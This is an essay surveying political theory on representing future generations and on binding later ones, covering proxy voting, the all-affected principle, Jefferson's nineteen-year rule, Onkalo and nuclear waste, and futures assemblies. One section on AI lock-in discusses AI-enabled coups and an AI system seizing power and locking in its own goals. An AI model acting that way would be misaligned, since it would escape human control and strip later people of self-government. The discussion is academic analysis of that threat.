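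Anja Karnein asks whether we can represent future generations in her chapter of *Institutions for Future Generations* (edited by González-Ricoy and Gosseries, 2016). According to Zwarthoed, her model relies on surrogates, whose personal characteristics or the positions they defend show that they are suited to speak for a group. Campos replies that this is only what Pitkin called descriptive representation. A random sample of Britons, for example, represents the British public in this sense because it resembles them, but it has no authority to sign a treaty for Britain.

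Thompson accepts that representatives of the future cannot have constituents in the normal sense. He wants living people to act as trustees of the democratic process, so that later citizens can make informed decisions together about whatever they turn out to need. An ordinary trustee, by contrast, uses her own judgment about what is good for the people she represents. In a modest version of Thompson's proposal, each generation leaves the next at least as much capacity to govern itself as it has, which he compares to John Locke's rule that people may take land if they leave "enough, and as good" for others. In a more demanding version, each generation gives later ones as much control as it can without reducing its own.

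Thompson's trustees don't need to know who will exist or what those people will want. They are accountable to the requirements of their role, and Thompson admits that future citizens cannot hold them to account. His idea applies well to permanent tyranny and unrecoverable collapse, because both would destroy self-government. It offers less protection against harms that could leave democracy working, such as a country running out of groundwater.

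Beckman (2023), in *Democratic Legitimacy, Institutions for Future Generations and the Problem of Constitutional Power*, disputes the claim that a democracy is legitimate only if it includes future generations. He argues that legitimacy requires people to take part in decisions and to have power over the constitutional rules. Proxies might be able to take part in decisions for the unborn, but giving the unborn power over the constitution is harder, because a proxy who helped rewrite it would be using her own power and could not pass it on to them.

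### Who counts as affected

The democratic argument for including future people usually starts from the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The principle explains what was wrong with denying women the vote, and it seems to apply to anyone who will live with today's nuclear waste. Lawrence and Reder (2025) draw on the principle in discussing proxy representation at the international level.

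Applying the all-affected principle is circular, because who is affected depends on what people decide, and that depends on who takes part. Robert Goodin avoids the circle by including everyone whose interests any possible decision, on any possible agenda, would probably affect. Campos quotes him as saying that this could mean "virtually everyone in all possible and future worlds". For example, a parliament with nuclear weapons could always vote to use them, so everyone who might ever be born would have a claim to a say in its decisions.

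Clare Heyward objected in 2008 that the principle fails when a decision determines who will exist. Because of the non-identity problem, it is unclear how an energy policy affects the interests of people who would not have existed without it.

In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation*, Tännsjö uses the same problem to defend the all affected principle. He argues that ordinary political decisions do not affect people in the distant future, so the principle does not entitle them to take part. He still thinks dumping waste on them is wrong, but only on a moral view that allows an act to be wrong without wronging anyone. This defence preserves the principle, but makes it irrelevant to most of the concerns that lead people to want a voice for future generations.

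Beckman has suggested counting people as "affected" by a decision only if it fixes their legal rights and duties. On this reading, today's decisions do not affect future people, because each generation can change the laws it inherits. That is a good answer for pension rules but a poor one for a law that permits a leaky waste dump, because people in 2200 could repeal the law and still have the waste in their water. It is also a poor answer for a decision that leads to extinction, because nobody would be left to repeal it.

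### Votes by number or by stake

Suppose future people count as affected, and each should have the same voting power as a living person. Barrett and Schmidt cite an estimate of 10,000 future people for each living person. On that estimate, the living would have about 0.01% of the votes and would lose whenever the representatives of the unborn voted together.

Reserving a fixed share of seats avoids this but gives up equal representation. If future people had 5% of the seats, each living person would have about 190,000 times as much representation as each future person. Thompson calls such quotas arbitrary and doubts that so few representatives would have much influence.

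Another option is to weight votes by what people have at stake. In *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (Roussos and Bowman, eds., 2021), Gustaf Arrhenius examines versions of the all-affected principle that give people influence in proportion to how much a decision affects them. Future people would then have a great deal of say over nuclear waste but none over next year's bus timetable. Angell and Huseby (2020) ask whether the all-affected principle allows, forbids or requires unequal votes. If it requires them, votes would also be unequal among living people, and a landlord with fifty houses might claim more votes on housing policy than a tenant.

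Stakes are especially hard to measure when a decision settles who will exist. Tännsjö imagines one policy that leads to ten billion very happy people and another that leads to eleven billion different people whose lives are barely worth living. If only those who will actually exist have representatives, whichever policy is chosen will satisfy them. If all the possible people have one vote each, the eleven billion win. Weighting the votes by how much each person gains from existing reverses the result. If a very happy life is worth 90 and a life barely worth living is worth 1, the ten billion have 900 billion votes against 11 billion. But more than 900 billion people with lives barely worth living would outvote them, so weighted voting leads to Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion.

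Arrhenius gives future people "guardian angels" who vote in their interests, as Bowman (2022) explains in *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory*. He finds that some versions of the all-affected principle then lead to total utilitarianism. Tännsjö, a total utilitarian, doesn't mind this result. But this way of representing future people cannot be a neutral procedure for those who disagree about population ethics, because it leads to one side's answer.

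One way to avoid counting votes, which Zwarthoed mentions, is to limit what the living may decide, for example by giving representatives of future people a veto. The representatives would still need to know when to use it.

### Conflicts between future generations

Future generations can have opposed interests. Suppose a government can build a cheap waste store that will last 2,000 years or an expensive one that will last 10,000. The next generation will pay for the store through its taxes, while the hundredth, some 2,500 years from now, will drink contaminated water if the cheap store leaks. A lawyer asked to represent two clients with such opposed interests would have to drop one.

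Thompson's modest rule protects distant generations as long as each one passes on what it received. It works badly for delayed harms, because eighty generations could each hand on healthy institutions and a waste store that was still sound but slowly wearing out. Thompson thinks a good starting point is a rule he takes from Rawls, that people should treat later generations as they would want earlier ones to have treated them. By that rule, anyone who imagines living beside the old store would want its builders to have paid for the better one, if the cost was bearable. A representative would need some such rule of fairness before she could decide which generation to side with.

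### Values that may change

We can be more confident about future people's basic needs than about their other preferences. They will almost certainly want clean water and food, and the philosopher Brian Barry thought them unlikely to want skin cancer or soil erosion. Thompson says we cannot be confident that they will want national parks. If people in 2200 preferred houses to parks, a representative who followed their wishes would allow building on the parks, while one who followed her own idea of a good life would keep them. Keeping the parks also has a practical advantage, because later people can build on a forest much more easily than they can restore one.

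Living people also influence what later generations will want. Zwarthoed points out that education and inherited institutions make the preferences of the next few generations easier to predict. They also make those preferences a doubtful guide, because a permanent tyranny could teach its subjects to be content. Thompson's standard rules out such a tyranny because it requires that citizens be able to form settled, well-informed judgments of their own. It leaves them free to choose a different kind of democracy, but it would protect democracy even if they had thought carefully and no longer wanted it.

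The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Representing future generations in the political process* suggests deferring partly to later people's values, as a form of moral cooperation over time. People today would give weight to the values of people in 2200, just as they would like people in the past to have given weight to theirs. Deference is attractive where values differ harmlessly, but much less so if people in 2200 come to approve of slavery. A representative would have to use her own values to decide where deference ends.

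### Voting on whether anyone will follow

A representative who speaks only for people who will actually exist has good reason to vote for a technology that would provide cheap energy forever but has a 1% chance of causing human extinction. Her constituents will enjoy the energy if the technology works, and she will have no constituents if it causes extinction. Campos discusses the idea of judging representatives by whether the people they spoke for later approve. This has the same flaw, because there will be people to judge her vote only if the technology didn't cause extinction.

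If every possible person had a guardian to vote on their behalf, the guardians would vote against a technology with a 1% risk of causing extinction. With 100 trillion future lives at stake, the expected loss would be a trillion lives, more than a hundred times the number of people alive today. But they would also vote for a larger population whenever the extra people would have lives worth living, and against every couple's decision to stop at two children. Anyone who wants the guardians to vote on extinction risk has to explain why they should not also vote on family size.

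Thompson's trustees could oppose the gamble because it might end everything, including democracy. However, Thompson assumes there will be later citizens and asks only what they should inherit. If everyone chose Parfit's thousand-year lives without children, citizens would keep full control of their government until the last of them died. Thompson writes that what needs representing is "something like the value of human flourishing in the future", and that ordinary political representation does not fit such an abstract value.

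Tännsjö's solution is for the living to vote for what they believe is morally right, rather than treat such votes as a way of adding up interests. He argues that democracy is then useful because many people together are more likely to find the right answer. He relies on a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet. If each of 101 voters judges independently and has a 55% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. But if each has only a 45% chance, the majority will be right about 16% of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further. So if most people share a bias towards the present, a larger electorate will be more likely to choose wrongly.

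### Young people and parents as proxies

Young people seem like natural proxies for future generations because they will live in more of the future. At a constant extinction risk of 0.2% a year, the risk of extinction within a person's lifetime is 12% for someone with 65 years left and 3% for someone with 15. Juliana Bidadanure has considered reserving seats for young representatives partly for this reason, and Philippe Van Parijs has discussed taking the vote away from the oldest citizens. According to Bowman's summary of his paper, Axel Gosseries finds some initial plausibility in the arguments for giving older people's votes less weight, but concludes that they face serious and perhaps insurmountable objections.

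Young people have a personal reason to care about the next 65 years, because they may live through them, but not about a leak in 2226. There is also little evidence that they vote more patiently. Campos says that young adults tend to think in terms of urgency and take more risks than older adults, and cites two studies from the 1990s. One of these, by Laura Carstensen and colleagues, is weak support for the claim about urgency, because its theory is that people who see plenty of time ahead invest more in learning, while those who feel time running out care more about present emotions. If young adults do take more risks, and this carries over into politics, it would be a drawback in someone representing people whose existence is at stake.

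Parents might care about more distant generations through their children. Tännsjö thinks this concern reaches grandchildren and perhaps one or two generations more. In his British experiment, Barnfield found little sign that this concern changes how people value distant benefits, though he did not test whether parents would vote differently if they also cast votes on their children's behalf.

Campos lists several problems with giving parents extra votes. Large families would gain power. The scheme also relies on parents voting in their children's interest, but they would probably not distinguish it from their own, so the parents' votes might just be counted twice. Thompson thinks such schemes do little directly for distant generations, though they could encourage politicians to look further ahead.

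Campos proposes that governments represent children without giving them the vote. Children are already subject to the law, and a child born today has an interest in how the country will be run in 2090. People born in 2070 will share that interest, so a government that considers children's whole lives also protects many people not yet born. Each new generation of children extends the protection further. But no child alive today shares an interest with the people of 2226, so this method can address their problems only if there is still time to act once children who share their interests have been born.

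### Consideration without representation

The philosopher Jensen argues in *Future generations in democracy* (2015) that defenders of representing future generations overlook its democratic costs. Jensen argues that such representation violates political equality, risks distorting debate and undermines the autonomy of the living. In Jensen's view, citizens and legislators should instead debate impartially and give enough consideration to everyone's interests. For example, a parliament could require a debate on how each energy bill would affect people in 2100, without giving anyone an extra vote.

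Jensen also describes a "Münchhausen problem", named after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. Living people who care too little about the future will choose poor representatives for it, while those who care enough do not need special representatives. Zwarthoed replies that hearing the case for future people may change what citizens care about. This is possible but needs evidence. A stronger reply is that people can care about the future and still neglect it, because they misjudge the risks or because nobody in government has the job of raising them. A spokesperson could help with both problems without changing anyone's values, but would not need special votes to do so.

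Könczöl (2013), in *Future Generations and Deliberative Democracy*, argues that future people have no actual rights or interests to represent, but that they matter to people alive now. He would build institutions on that psychological fact. This approach avoids most of the puzzles about representing people who do not yet exist, and it resembles Shulman and Thornley's proposal that governments fund longtermist projects to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for them.

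Thompson objects to making the protection of future generations depend on how much people today happen to care about them. He wants representatives to act in ways they could justify to later people, even if current voters lose interest. But current voters would still choose those representatives and pay for their work, and a later parliament could abolish their office.

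## Binding later generations

A parliament can protect an office or a safety rule from its successors by making it hard to abolish. Safeguards against existential risk seem to need this, since a ban on engineering deadly pathogens does little for people in 2100 if the government of 2040 repeals it. But the people the ban protects also have to live under it, and they may have good reasons to want something else. In *Constitutions and Future Generations*, the philosopher Axel Gosseries writes that constitutional guarantees can protect later generations from earlier ones, but that the more rigid the guarantees are, the more they threaten generational sovereignty, each generation's claim to govern itself without earlier ones binding it.

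### Jefferson's nineteen years

*Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter written in September 1789, argues that one generation has no right to bind another. Jefferson wrote that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and take what it produces during their lives. If people could leave their debts to their successors, he argued, they could consume several generations' income in advance, and the earth would then belong to the dead.

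Jefferson wanted to know how long a decision stays valid. He first imagined a generation whose members all come of age at 21 on the same day and die together 34 years later. They could take on a 34-year debt at 21, but only a one-year debt at 54. Real populations change daily, so he used a French mortality table to calculate how long it takes for half of the adults alive at any moment to die. The answer was 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. He concluded that every debt, law and constitution should expire after that time. People live longer now, and the same method would give 30 years if everyone lived to 81 and the population stayed constant.

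Jefferson expected the objection that later generations can repeal a law they dislike. He replied that factions, bribery and unequal representation often block repeal even when a majority wants it.

Jefferson's rule that laws should expire after 19 years would make safeguards against extinction hard to maintain. A law would need five renewals to last a century. If each renewal had a 90% chance of passing, the law would have a 59% chance of lasting a century and a 0.4% chance of lasting a thousand years. Even with a 99% chance at each renewal, it would have only a 59% chance of lasting a thousand years.

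In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790), Madison replied that the idea was a great one but would not work in practice. A constitution that kept expiring would lose the respect that comes with age, and the country might be left with no government. If ordinary laws expired, most property rights would lapse with them, and people would fight over what should replace them.

Madison also disagreed with Jefferson in principle about debts. He argued that the living receive from nature only the earth in its natural state, while the improvements come from the dead, who may attach conditions to them. He added that some debts, such as those taken on to repel an invasion, also benefit people not yet born. He thought it fair to pass on burdens as long as they did not exceed the benefits passed on with them.

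Madison's test favours a safeguard that prevents extinction, since later people benefit from it far more than its upkeep burdens them. But the living weigh the benefits against the burdens, and they can persuade themselves that almost any burden they impose is good for later people. Madison saw this danger and hoped that Jefferson's principle would be a "salutary curb" on unjust burdens.

His other argument, that people tacitly accept the laws they inherit unless they explicitly object, is weaker. Silence is little evidence of acceptance when objecting achieves nothing, so the harder a safeguard is to repeal, the less its survival shows that later people accept it.

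### Sovereignty and the rights of later people

In *Sovereignty across living generations*, Gosseries (2025) defends a view close to Jefferson's against the philosopher Alessandro Ferrara. Ferrara thinks the living are one segment of a people that extends over many generations, and so may not remake the constitution as they please. Gosseries replies with the all-affected principle, arguing that because nothing affects the dead any longer, their decisions have no authority over the living.

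He accepts that people have a duty to leave good institutions behind, and that stability is a good reason to respect inherited rules for amending a constitution. But he denies that later people owe obedience to the founders. On this view, people in 2100 may have a strong moral reason to obey a ban on engineered pathogens because it protects them and their successors, but the fact that a parliament passed it in 2026 gives them no such reason. Constitutions also tend to be short-lived. Gosseries notes that written ones last less than 20 years on average.

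He and the political theorist Ludvig Beckman have doubted whether the dead can subject later people to their will, since the dead cannot enforce anything. Magaña and González-Ricoy (2025) answer that later officials can enforce it for them. They compare a judge who applies an old constitution to a line manager who enforces head office's rules. This subjection lasts only while officials treat the inherited law as a reason to act and have the power to enforce it. They distinguish it from inherited constraint, such as the standard keyboard layout, which limits people's choices without commanding anyone.

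A generation can have full legal authority and still be able to do very little, for example if it inherits heavy debts and poisoned farmland. *Generational Sovereignty* (Gosseries 2016) distinguishes "jurisdictional" from "effective" sovereignty, roughly the authority to decide and the real power to do so. Gosseries argues that most of the reforms proposed in a collection he co-edited would share effective sovereignty more fairly between generations, with a limited loss of jurisdictional sovereignty. Extinction is the extreme case because it leaves nobody to exercise either kind of sovereignty.

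Düvel and Schmidt want to weigh sovereignty against later people's basic rights. They think this is easy when a small loss of sovereignty would remove a serious threat to those rights. They also hold that a measure is disproportionate if a milder one would protect the same rights, which counts against entrenching a rule permanently when thirty years would be enough.

Düvel and Schmidt point out that the burden of a safeguard falls on people in the near future, who might not have chosen it. The conflict is therefore often between two groups of later people, those who will live under the safeguard and those who would otherwise inherit the damage. An appeal to sovereignty cannot favour only the first group. Düvel and Schmidt seem right that sovereignty has no automatic priority. But if the present generation weighs these claims once and for everyone, later people cannot make a judgement that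 they may be better placed to make.

### Ulysses and the mast

Düvel and Schmidt compare entrenched policies to Ulysses' decision to have himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song without going to them. The comparison makes binding seem sensible. For example, a government that expects later ministers to keep postponing the purchase of masks has a reason to take that choice away from them.

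But Ulysses bound himself, knew what the danger was, and was untied once the ship had passed. A generation that entrenches a law binds people who had no part in the decision, often with no end date, against dangers it can barely foresee. The political theorist Jon Elster, who did much to popularise the comparison, later emphasised that constitution-makers often aim to bind others. *Reciprocity, Boundaries, and Regression*, a critique of Ferrara, argues that because future people cannot be parties to a bargain, committing them to one may be domination rather than democratic self-government.

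Jefferson's method shows how quickly the comparison wears out. In a constant population where everyone lives to 81, five-sixths of the adults living under a law after ten years were already adults when it passed. After 30 years the share is half, and after 60 years it is zero. A ten-year rule is therefore mostly self-binding. (If Ferrara is right that a people is a single author across generations, the comparison holds for longer.)

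Ulysses also told his crew to tighten the ropes if he begged for release. That was wise for an hour at sea, but when a rule is meant to last a century, treating every request for repeal as a temptation would prevent people from correcting a mistake.

### Ways of lasting

Safeguards differ in what happens if everyone neglects them, as well as in how hard they are to repeal.

| Safeguard | If nobody acts | What it usually takes to end it |
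|---|---|---|
| Constitutional clause | Stays in force | A large majority, or repeated votes |
| Treaty | Usually stays in force | Notice of withdrawal |
| Independent agency | Stops working when its money or staff run out | An ordinary law or a budget cut |
| Law with a sunset clause | Expires on a fixed date | Nothing |
| Sealed physical barrier | Stays in place | Breaking it open |

*Legitimate Intergenerational Constitutionalism* raises the concern that constitutional clauses protecting future generations may be impossible to adapt when circumstances change. Vague wording makes them easier to adapt but gives more power to the judges who interpret them. Sweden requires parliament to pass a constitutional amendment twice, with an election in between. A rule like this can stop a government from scrapping a safeguard in a panic, while letting voters decide within a few years whether to keep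 it.

Treaties add pressure from other countries. Düvel and Schmidt give the example of former Soviet republics that joined the European Union, which made it harder for later governments to undo market reforms and the rule of law. But countries can leave treaties, as Britain did when it left the EU in 2020. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003.

An independent agency can keep expert staff through changes of government, but a legislature can close it or cut its funding, as happened to Israel's commissioner for future generations.

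Sunset clauses, which make a law expire on a set date, come closest to Jefferson's proposal. They force each parliament to reconsider, but they also let protection lapse through neglect. Several provisions of the main American law on pandemic preparedness expired in September 2023 because Congress had not renewed them.

A better arrangement for existential risk is a compulsory review that leaves the safeguard in force unless people decide otherwise. Fourteen American states ask voters at fixed intervals whether to call a constitutional convention, and keep the existing constitution if voters say no. In *Whose Constitution?* (2019), Tremmel likewise rejects very rigid constitutions and recommends reform commissions at regular intervals. Reviews do not guarantee that anyone will look hard at a danger that has not appeared for fifty years, but they make people less likely to forget it, and the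 safeguard stays in force if they do.

### Nuclear waste

Governments have planned further ahead for nuclear waste than for almost anything else. A leaking store would not threaten humanity's survival, but spent fuel stays dangerous for tens of thousands of years, so planners have had to decide whether to rely on later generations at all.

The Finnish government licensed Onkalo, the world's first permanent repository for spent nuclear fuel, on 22 October 2026, as its builder, Posiva, announced in *Historiallinen päätös* (2026). Onkalo lies under the island of Olkiluoto. Posiva will seal the fuel in iron-and-copper canisters and place them in tunnels 400 to 450 metres down in the bedrock, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026). The licence covers up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium, or about 3,300 canisters.

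Disposal has not begun. World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports that the Finnish nuclear regulator must first inspect the facility, and that Posiva has not given a starting date. Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026) gives the expected start as the first half of 2027.

Onkalo should need no upkeep once it is sealed, but Posiva expects to keep working until the 2120s before it fills in the tunnels. Preparations have already lasted more than 40 years, so the whole project would span about 35 four-year terms of the Finnish parliament. The licence runs only to the end of 2070, according to Demokraatti's *Posivalle vihreää valoa* (2026), so a later government will have to approve any further work. Posiva must also submit a new safety assessment within ten years. After closure,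 responsibility passes to the state, and Posiva has to preserve the essential records for it.

Nuclear waste stored above ground needs guardians for as long as it is dangerous. If there is a 0.1% chance each year that war, collapse or neglect ends the guarding for good, the chance that the waste is still guarded is 37% after 1,000 years and about one in 22,000 after 10,000 years. American disposal rules let planners count on guards and fences for at most 100 years after closure. Guarded storage is still the usual arrangement today, because most countries have nowhere else to put the waste. An AFP report carried by TerraDaily says that most nuclear waste is in temporary storage, and Joule Post puts the American stock of spent fuel without a permanent site at about 95,000 tonnes.

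Official safety assessments for nuclear waste repositories cover far longer periods than the 125 years at which British Treasury appraisals stopped. American regulators require a 10,000-year assessment for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico, which holds waste from the nuclear weapons programme. They set the same period for a planned repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, but after a court rejected it in 2004 they extended it to one million years, which is also the German standard. Finnish rules limit people's radiation doses for at least several thousand years and limit releases from the repository after that. Joule Post gives Onkalo's intended period of isolation as at least 100,000 years. Assessments can cover such long periods because they mostly forecast changes in rock, water and copper rather than what later governments will do.

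Some people still prefer to leave nuclear waste in the care of guardians. In *Burying Uncertainty* (1993), the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette argued against permanent burial because nobody can be sure how a site will behave over thousands of years. She favoured monitored, retrievable storage. This leaves later generations more choices, such as repairing a leak or using the fuel, but it also obliges each of them to look after the waste, because neglecting it would be dangerous. French law takes a middle course by requiring that a deep repository remain reversible for at least a century.

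Once waste is sealed, the one remaining human danger is that someone will drill into it by accident. In 1993, Sandia National Laboratories published two expert teams' proposals for marking the New Mexico site for 10,000 years, including fields of giant spikes and warnings in several languages. In 1984, the linguist Thomas Sebeok had suggested that an "atomic priesthood" pass on the warning through rituals and legends, and that people periodically update the written message to current language.

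Critics fear that monuments at nuclear waste sites would attract the curious, much as the pyramids attracted robbers. They would rather bury the waste in rock that contains nothing worth mining and leave the site unmarked. That seems sensible for granite without useful minerals, but less so in New Mexico, where companies drill for oil and gas nearby. A priesthood has a further drawback, since it would create a permanent elite with secret knowledge in order to prevent a local accident.

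### Keeping options open

Onkalo, Finland's repository for spent nuclear fuel, makes one piece of land less useful to later people but doesn't require them to do anything. Among safeguards that do impose rules on later people, the important difference is between those that keep their options open and those that fix particular values or rulers in place. For example, a ban on a weapon that could kill everyone removes one option to protect all the others, whereas a constitution that makes one religion compulsory for ever protects only the views of the people who wrote it. Ord's long reflection rests on the same distinction, since it postpones irreversible choices until people understand them better.

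Some cases are harder to classify, such as a permanent ban on advanced AI. The ban might prevent extinction, but if a safe version of the technology could cure most diseases, the ban would also deny later people those cures. A ban that they could lift once an AI system passed agreed safety tests would deprive them of less, though the people who write the tests would still have a good deal of power over later generations.

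### Lock-in through advanced AI

Until now, every attempt to fix values or rulers in place has eventually weakened. Rulers die, their successors want other things, officials disobey and rivals invade. Barrett and Schmidt note that new technology could make institutions last longer. They cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that AI surveillance and life extension might let dictators stay in power for a very long time. They also mention that a very powerful AI system might keep whatever goals it starts with. Both would be examples of lock-in, in which one set of values or rulers becomes practically impossible to replace.

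In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the intellectual work people do, would remove the usual causes of institutional decay. Digital storage can preserve a detailed record of an institution's aims without loss. If three copies each have an independent one in 1,000 chance of an error at a given point, most of the copies will be wrong there only about three times in a million. With nine copies, the figure is about one in eight trillion.

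AI systems could then carry out those aims without ageing or dying, and could compare themselves with the stored originals to detect any drift. If most of the world's economic and military power backed such an institution, no one else would be strong enough to overthrow it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that it could pursue its aims for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

This claim is about what could become possible, and it depends on several conditions. One is that developers can make AI reliably pursue the aims they give it. If they cannot, people could not lock in the values they chose, although an AI system that seized power might lock in its own.

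Another objection is that a fixed text cannot settle cases its drafters never imagined, which is why judges still argue over old constitutions. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman answer that the institution could store far more than a text, including digital copies of human minds that it could consult about new cases. These copies would preserve the founders' judgement much better than a written clause, but two copies of the same founder might still disagree after hearing different arguments. The requirement that the institution have overwhelming power is perhaps the most demanding, since a regime that controlled only part of the world would have to adapt to its rivals or risk losing to them.

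Later work examines how such a regime might begin. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that a small group could use AI to seize power because it would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who have often stopped coups by refusing to take part. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill discusses other ways events this century could have lasting effects, including rulers who do not age.

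Thorstad doubts that institutions founded now could still be reducing risk in millions of years. If Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are right, both a safeguard and a tyranny could last that long. Suppose a world authority would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 2%, but has a 10% chance of becoming a tyranny. If people could eventually overthrow the tyranny and rebuild, total existential risk would fall to 2%. If the tyranny were permanent, it would itself count as an existential catastrophe, and total existential risk would be about 12%, higher than the 10% without the authority.

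This is a reason to make sure people can shut down any AI system that enforces a safeguard, and to require regular human approval for the system's powers. But a later government could misuse the power to repeal bad safeguards by repealing good ones, and a society that keeps this power has to accept that risk.

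## Designs for giving future generations a voice

Most of the bodies that reformers have proposed to speak for future generations would only advise elected governments, so they could not make any policy permanent. John and MacAskill propose three sources of advice: research institutes inside government, assemblies of randomly chosen citizens, and "posterity impact statements" on new laws. They also propose a chamber of parliament for the future, which could veto laws. Stephen Gardiner wants a global convention to work out what new institutions are needed.

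To compare these designs, suppose a government introduces a bill to license ten laboratories to make flu viruses more contagious, so that scientists can learn which strains to prepare vaccines against. Each laboratory has a one in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that starts a deadly pandemic, so the ten together have a chance of about 0.1% a year. That rises to 0.4% over the four years until the next election, 3% over 30 years and almost 10% over a century. Ministers can announce the laboratories this year and will probably have left office before an accident happens.

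| Design | Main cause of short-termism it addresses | What it could do to the bill | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research institute | Gaps in knowledge | Publish a report that parliament may have to answer | Accident records and risk models |
| Citizens' assembly | Elections and party conflict | Recommend changes or rejection | Expert testimony |
| Posterity impact statement | Gaps in knowledge, and no penalty for later harm | Delay it, or make it more expensive | A forecast of effects over decades |
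| Chamber for the future | Lack of motive, and elections | Block it, or insist on amendments | Long-term performance measures |
| Global convention | No institution with the job | Nothing directly | Whatever the delegates ask for |

### Advice from experts and citizens

A research institute would choose its own topics and publish regular reports on long-term trends and the likely effects of policies. John and MacAskill's main example is the US Office of Technology Assessment, which produced 750 studies before Congress closed it in 1995. In a 1990 survey, 91% of congressional staff rated its reports useful or very useful, though this doesn't show that anyone voted differently because of them.

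An institute could estimate the pathogen bill's risk over a century and compare it with the expected benefit from better vaccines, but it could not delay the vote. John and MacAskill suggest that the legislature could be required to read the institute's reports and respond, but ministers could reply that vaccines matter more and pass the bill unchanged.

John and MacAskill's "futures assembly" would have 50 to 250 citizens, chosen at random and serving for about two years on a legislator's salary. Members could not seek re-election, so they would lose nothing by opposing a popular bill. For example, they might question virologists and recommend licensing only the two most secure laboratories. Parliament could ignore their recommendations, but it might look bad for doing so. Ireland's citizens' assembly also had no binding powers, but its work led to the referendum that removed the country's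 constitutional ban on abortion.

Companies and armies hardly ever choose their decision-makers by lot, presumably because they want people with relevant skills. Assembly members would have expert help, and there is some evidence that they can follow it. John's later paper, *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability*, cites a British climate assembly in which 98% of members said they had understood almost everything in their group discussions. But people can understand a discussion and still misjudge a one in 10,000 risk on which the experts disagree.

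### Posterity impact statements

John and MacAskill would require a posterity impact statement for every bill with significant effects beyond the next two to four years. They model it on the environmental impact statements that many countries already require. Lord Bird's bill in the British House of Lords would have required public bodies to assess the effects of their proposals over at least 25 years, or explain why they did not need to. John and MacAskill prefer that assessments have no fixed time limit and apply no pure time preference.

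The penalty for a bad statement could be reputational or financial. In the stricter version, legislators would have to pay an insurance premium to cover the expected damage, less any expected benefits. If a pandemic would cost £1,000 billion and licensing ten laboratories creates a 0.1% yearly risk of one, the premium would be £1 billion a year. Licensing only two would cut it to £200 million, which gives ministers a strong reason to amend their own bill. But if the true risk is ten times lower, the premium for all ten should be only £100 million, and nobody has the data to tell which figure is right.

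Insurance also makes little sense for extinction, since no claimants would remain. The premium could still work as a tax on dangerous activities, but to set it, officials would have to decide what monetary value, if any, to put on the future lives that extinction would prevent.

Impact statements are the easiest of these designs to abuse. The physicist Jess Riedel, a co-author of *AGI and Lock-In*, asked in comments on John and MacAskill's paper whether people would use them mainly to block projects for short-term reasons, as they have used environmental statements. Residents who didn't want a laboratory nearby, for example, could sue on the grounds that the statement neglected effects in the 22nd century. John called this the trickiest of Riedel's points and agreed that people had often used environmental assessments to obstruct projects on spurious grounds. He suggested that an independent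 body write the new statements.

In the online discussion *evaluation of longtermist institutional reform*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposes giving enforcement to a single agency instead of leaving it to the courts. The government could dismiss the agency's head for unreasonable rulings, which would make someone answerable for needless delays. But a government determined to open the laboratories could also dismiss a head who objected.

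### A chamber for the future

John and MacAskill's most radical proposal is an upper house whose only task is to protect future generations. Its members would be citizens chosen at random, some from a pool of experts. Every law would need the consent of both houses, so the upper house could reject the pathogen bill or hold out for stricter rules. They regard this as speculative and a project for the coming decades and centuries. They think weaker bodies are more likely to survive a change of government.

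The chamber would have to justify its decisions by long-term performance measures, which it would set with an independent research institute. John's suggested measures for a futures assembly include the level of existential risk implied by prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. These markets are a poor guide to extinction because nobody could collect on a bet that it would happen.

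In his later paper, John returns to an assembly that mostly advises. It would have about 100 to 600 members, each serving a single term of three to five years. He considers letting it delay bills, though the courts or a large majority of legislators could override the delay. A government with enough votes could still pass the pathogen bill quickly, but one with a narrow majority would have to wait or negotiate.

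Random selection removes the pressure to win elections, but it doesn't give members a reason to work hard for people in 2100. To give them one, John and MacAskill propose "backwards pensioning", in which members' pensions depend on what later people think of their work.

### How the pension chain works

In a simple version, auditors in 2060 would decide the pensions of members who served in 2030. Members would have to be young enough when they served to enjoy the money later. The pensions would give them a reason to look 30 years ahead, but no further, because the auditors would have no stake in what happens after 2060.

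John extends the horizon by making the auditors accountable too. The 2060 assembly would set the pensions of the 2030 assembly's members, and the 2090 assembly would set those of the 2060 assembly's members, partly according to how well they had judged their predecessors. Suppose the 2030 assembly supported the pathogen bill, and by 2060 the laboratories had produced useful vaccines but had also become much more dangerous. If the 2060 assembly rewarded that decision, the 2090 assembly could cut the 2060 members' pensions. The 2030 assembly therefore has some reason to care about 2090 and, by the same reasoning, about later generations.

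In an appendix to John's paper, the economist Charlotte Siegmann works out when such a chain can hold. The main condition is

γ < 1 − δ.

Here γ is how much a member values giving £1 to her predecessors, compared with having £1 herself. The term 1 − δ is what a promise of £1 in 30 years is worth to her now, given her impatience and the chance that she dies or the scheme ends before then. If the condition fails, she cares more about being generous to undeserving predecessors than about losing her own pension.

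For example, suppose γ is 0.1. The member values £1 in 30 years at 55p today, has an 85% chance of living to collect it, and thinks there is a 70% chance that the scheme will still exist. The promise is worth about 33p to her, so the condition holds easily. If she thinks the scheme has only a 10% chance of surviving, the promise is worth less than 5p and the condition fails. The reward for judging fairly would then have to more than double with every generation to keep everyone honest.

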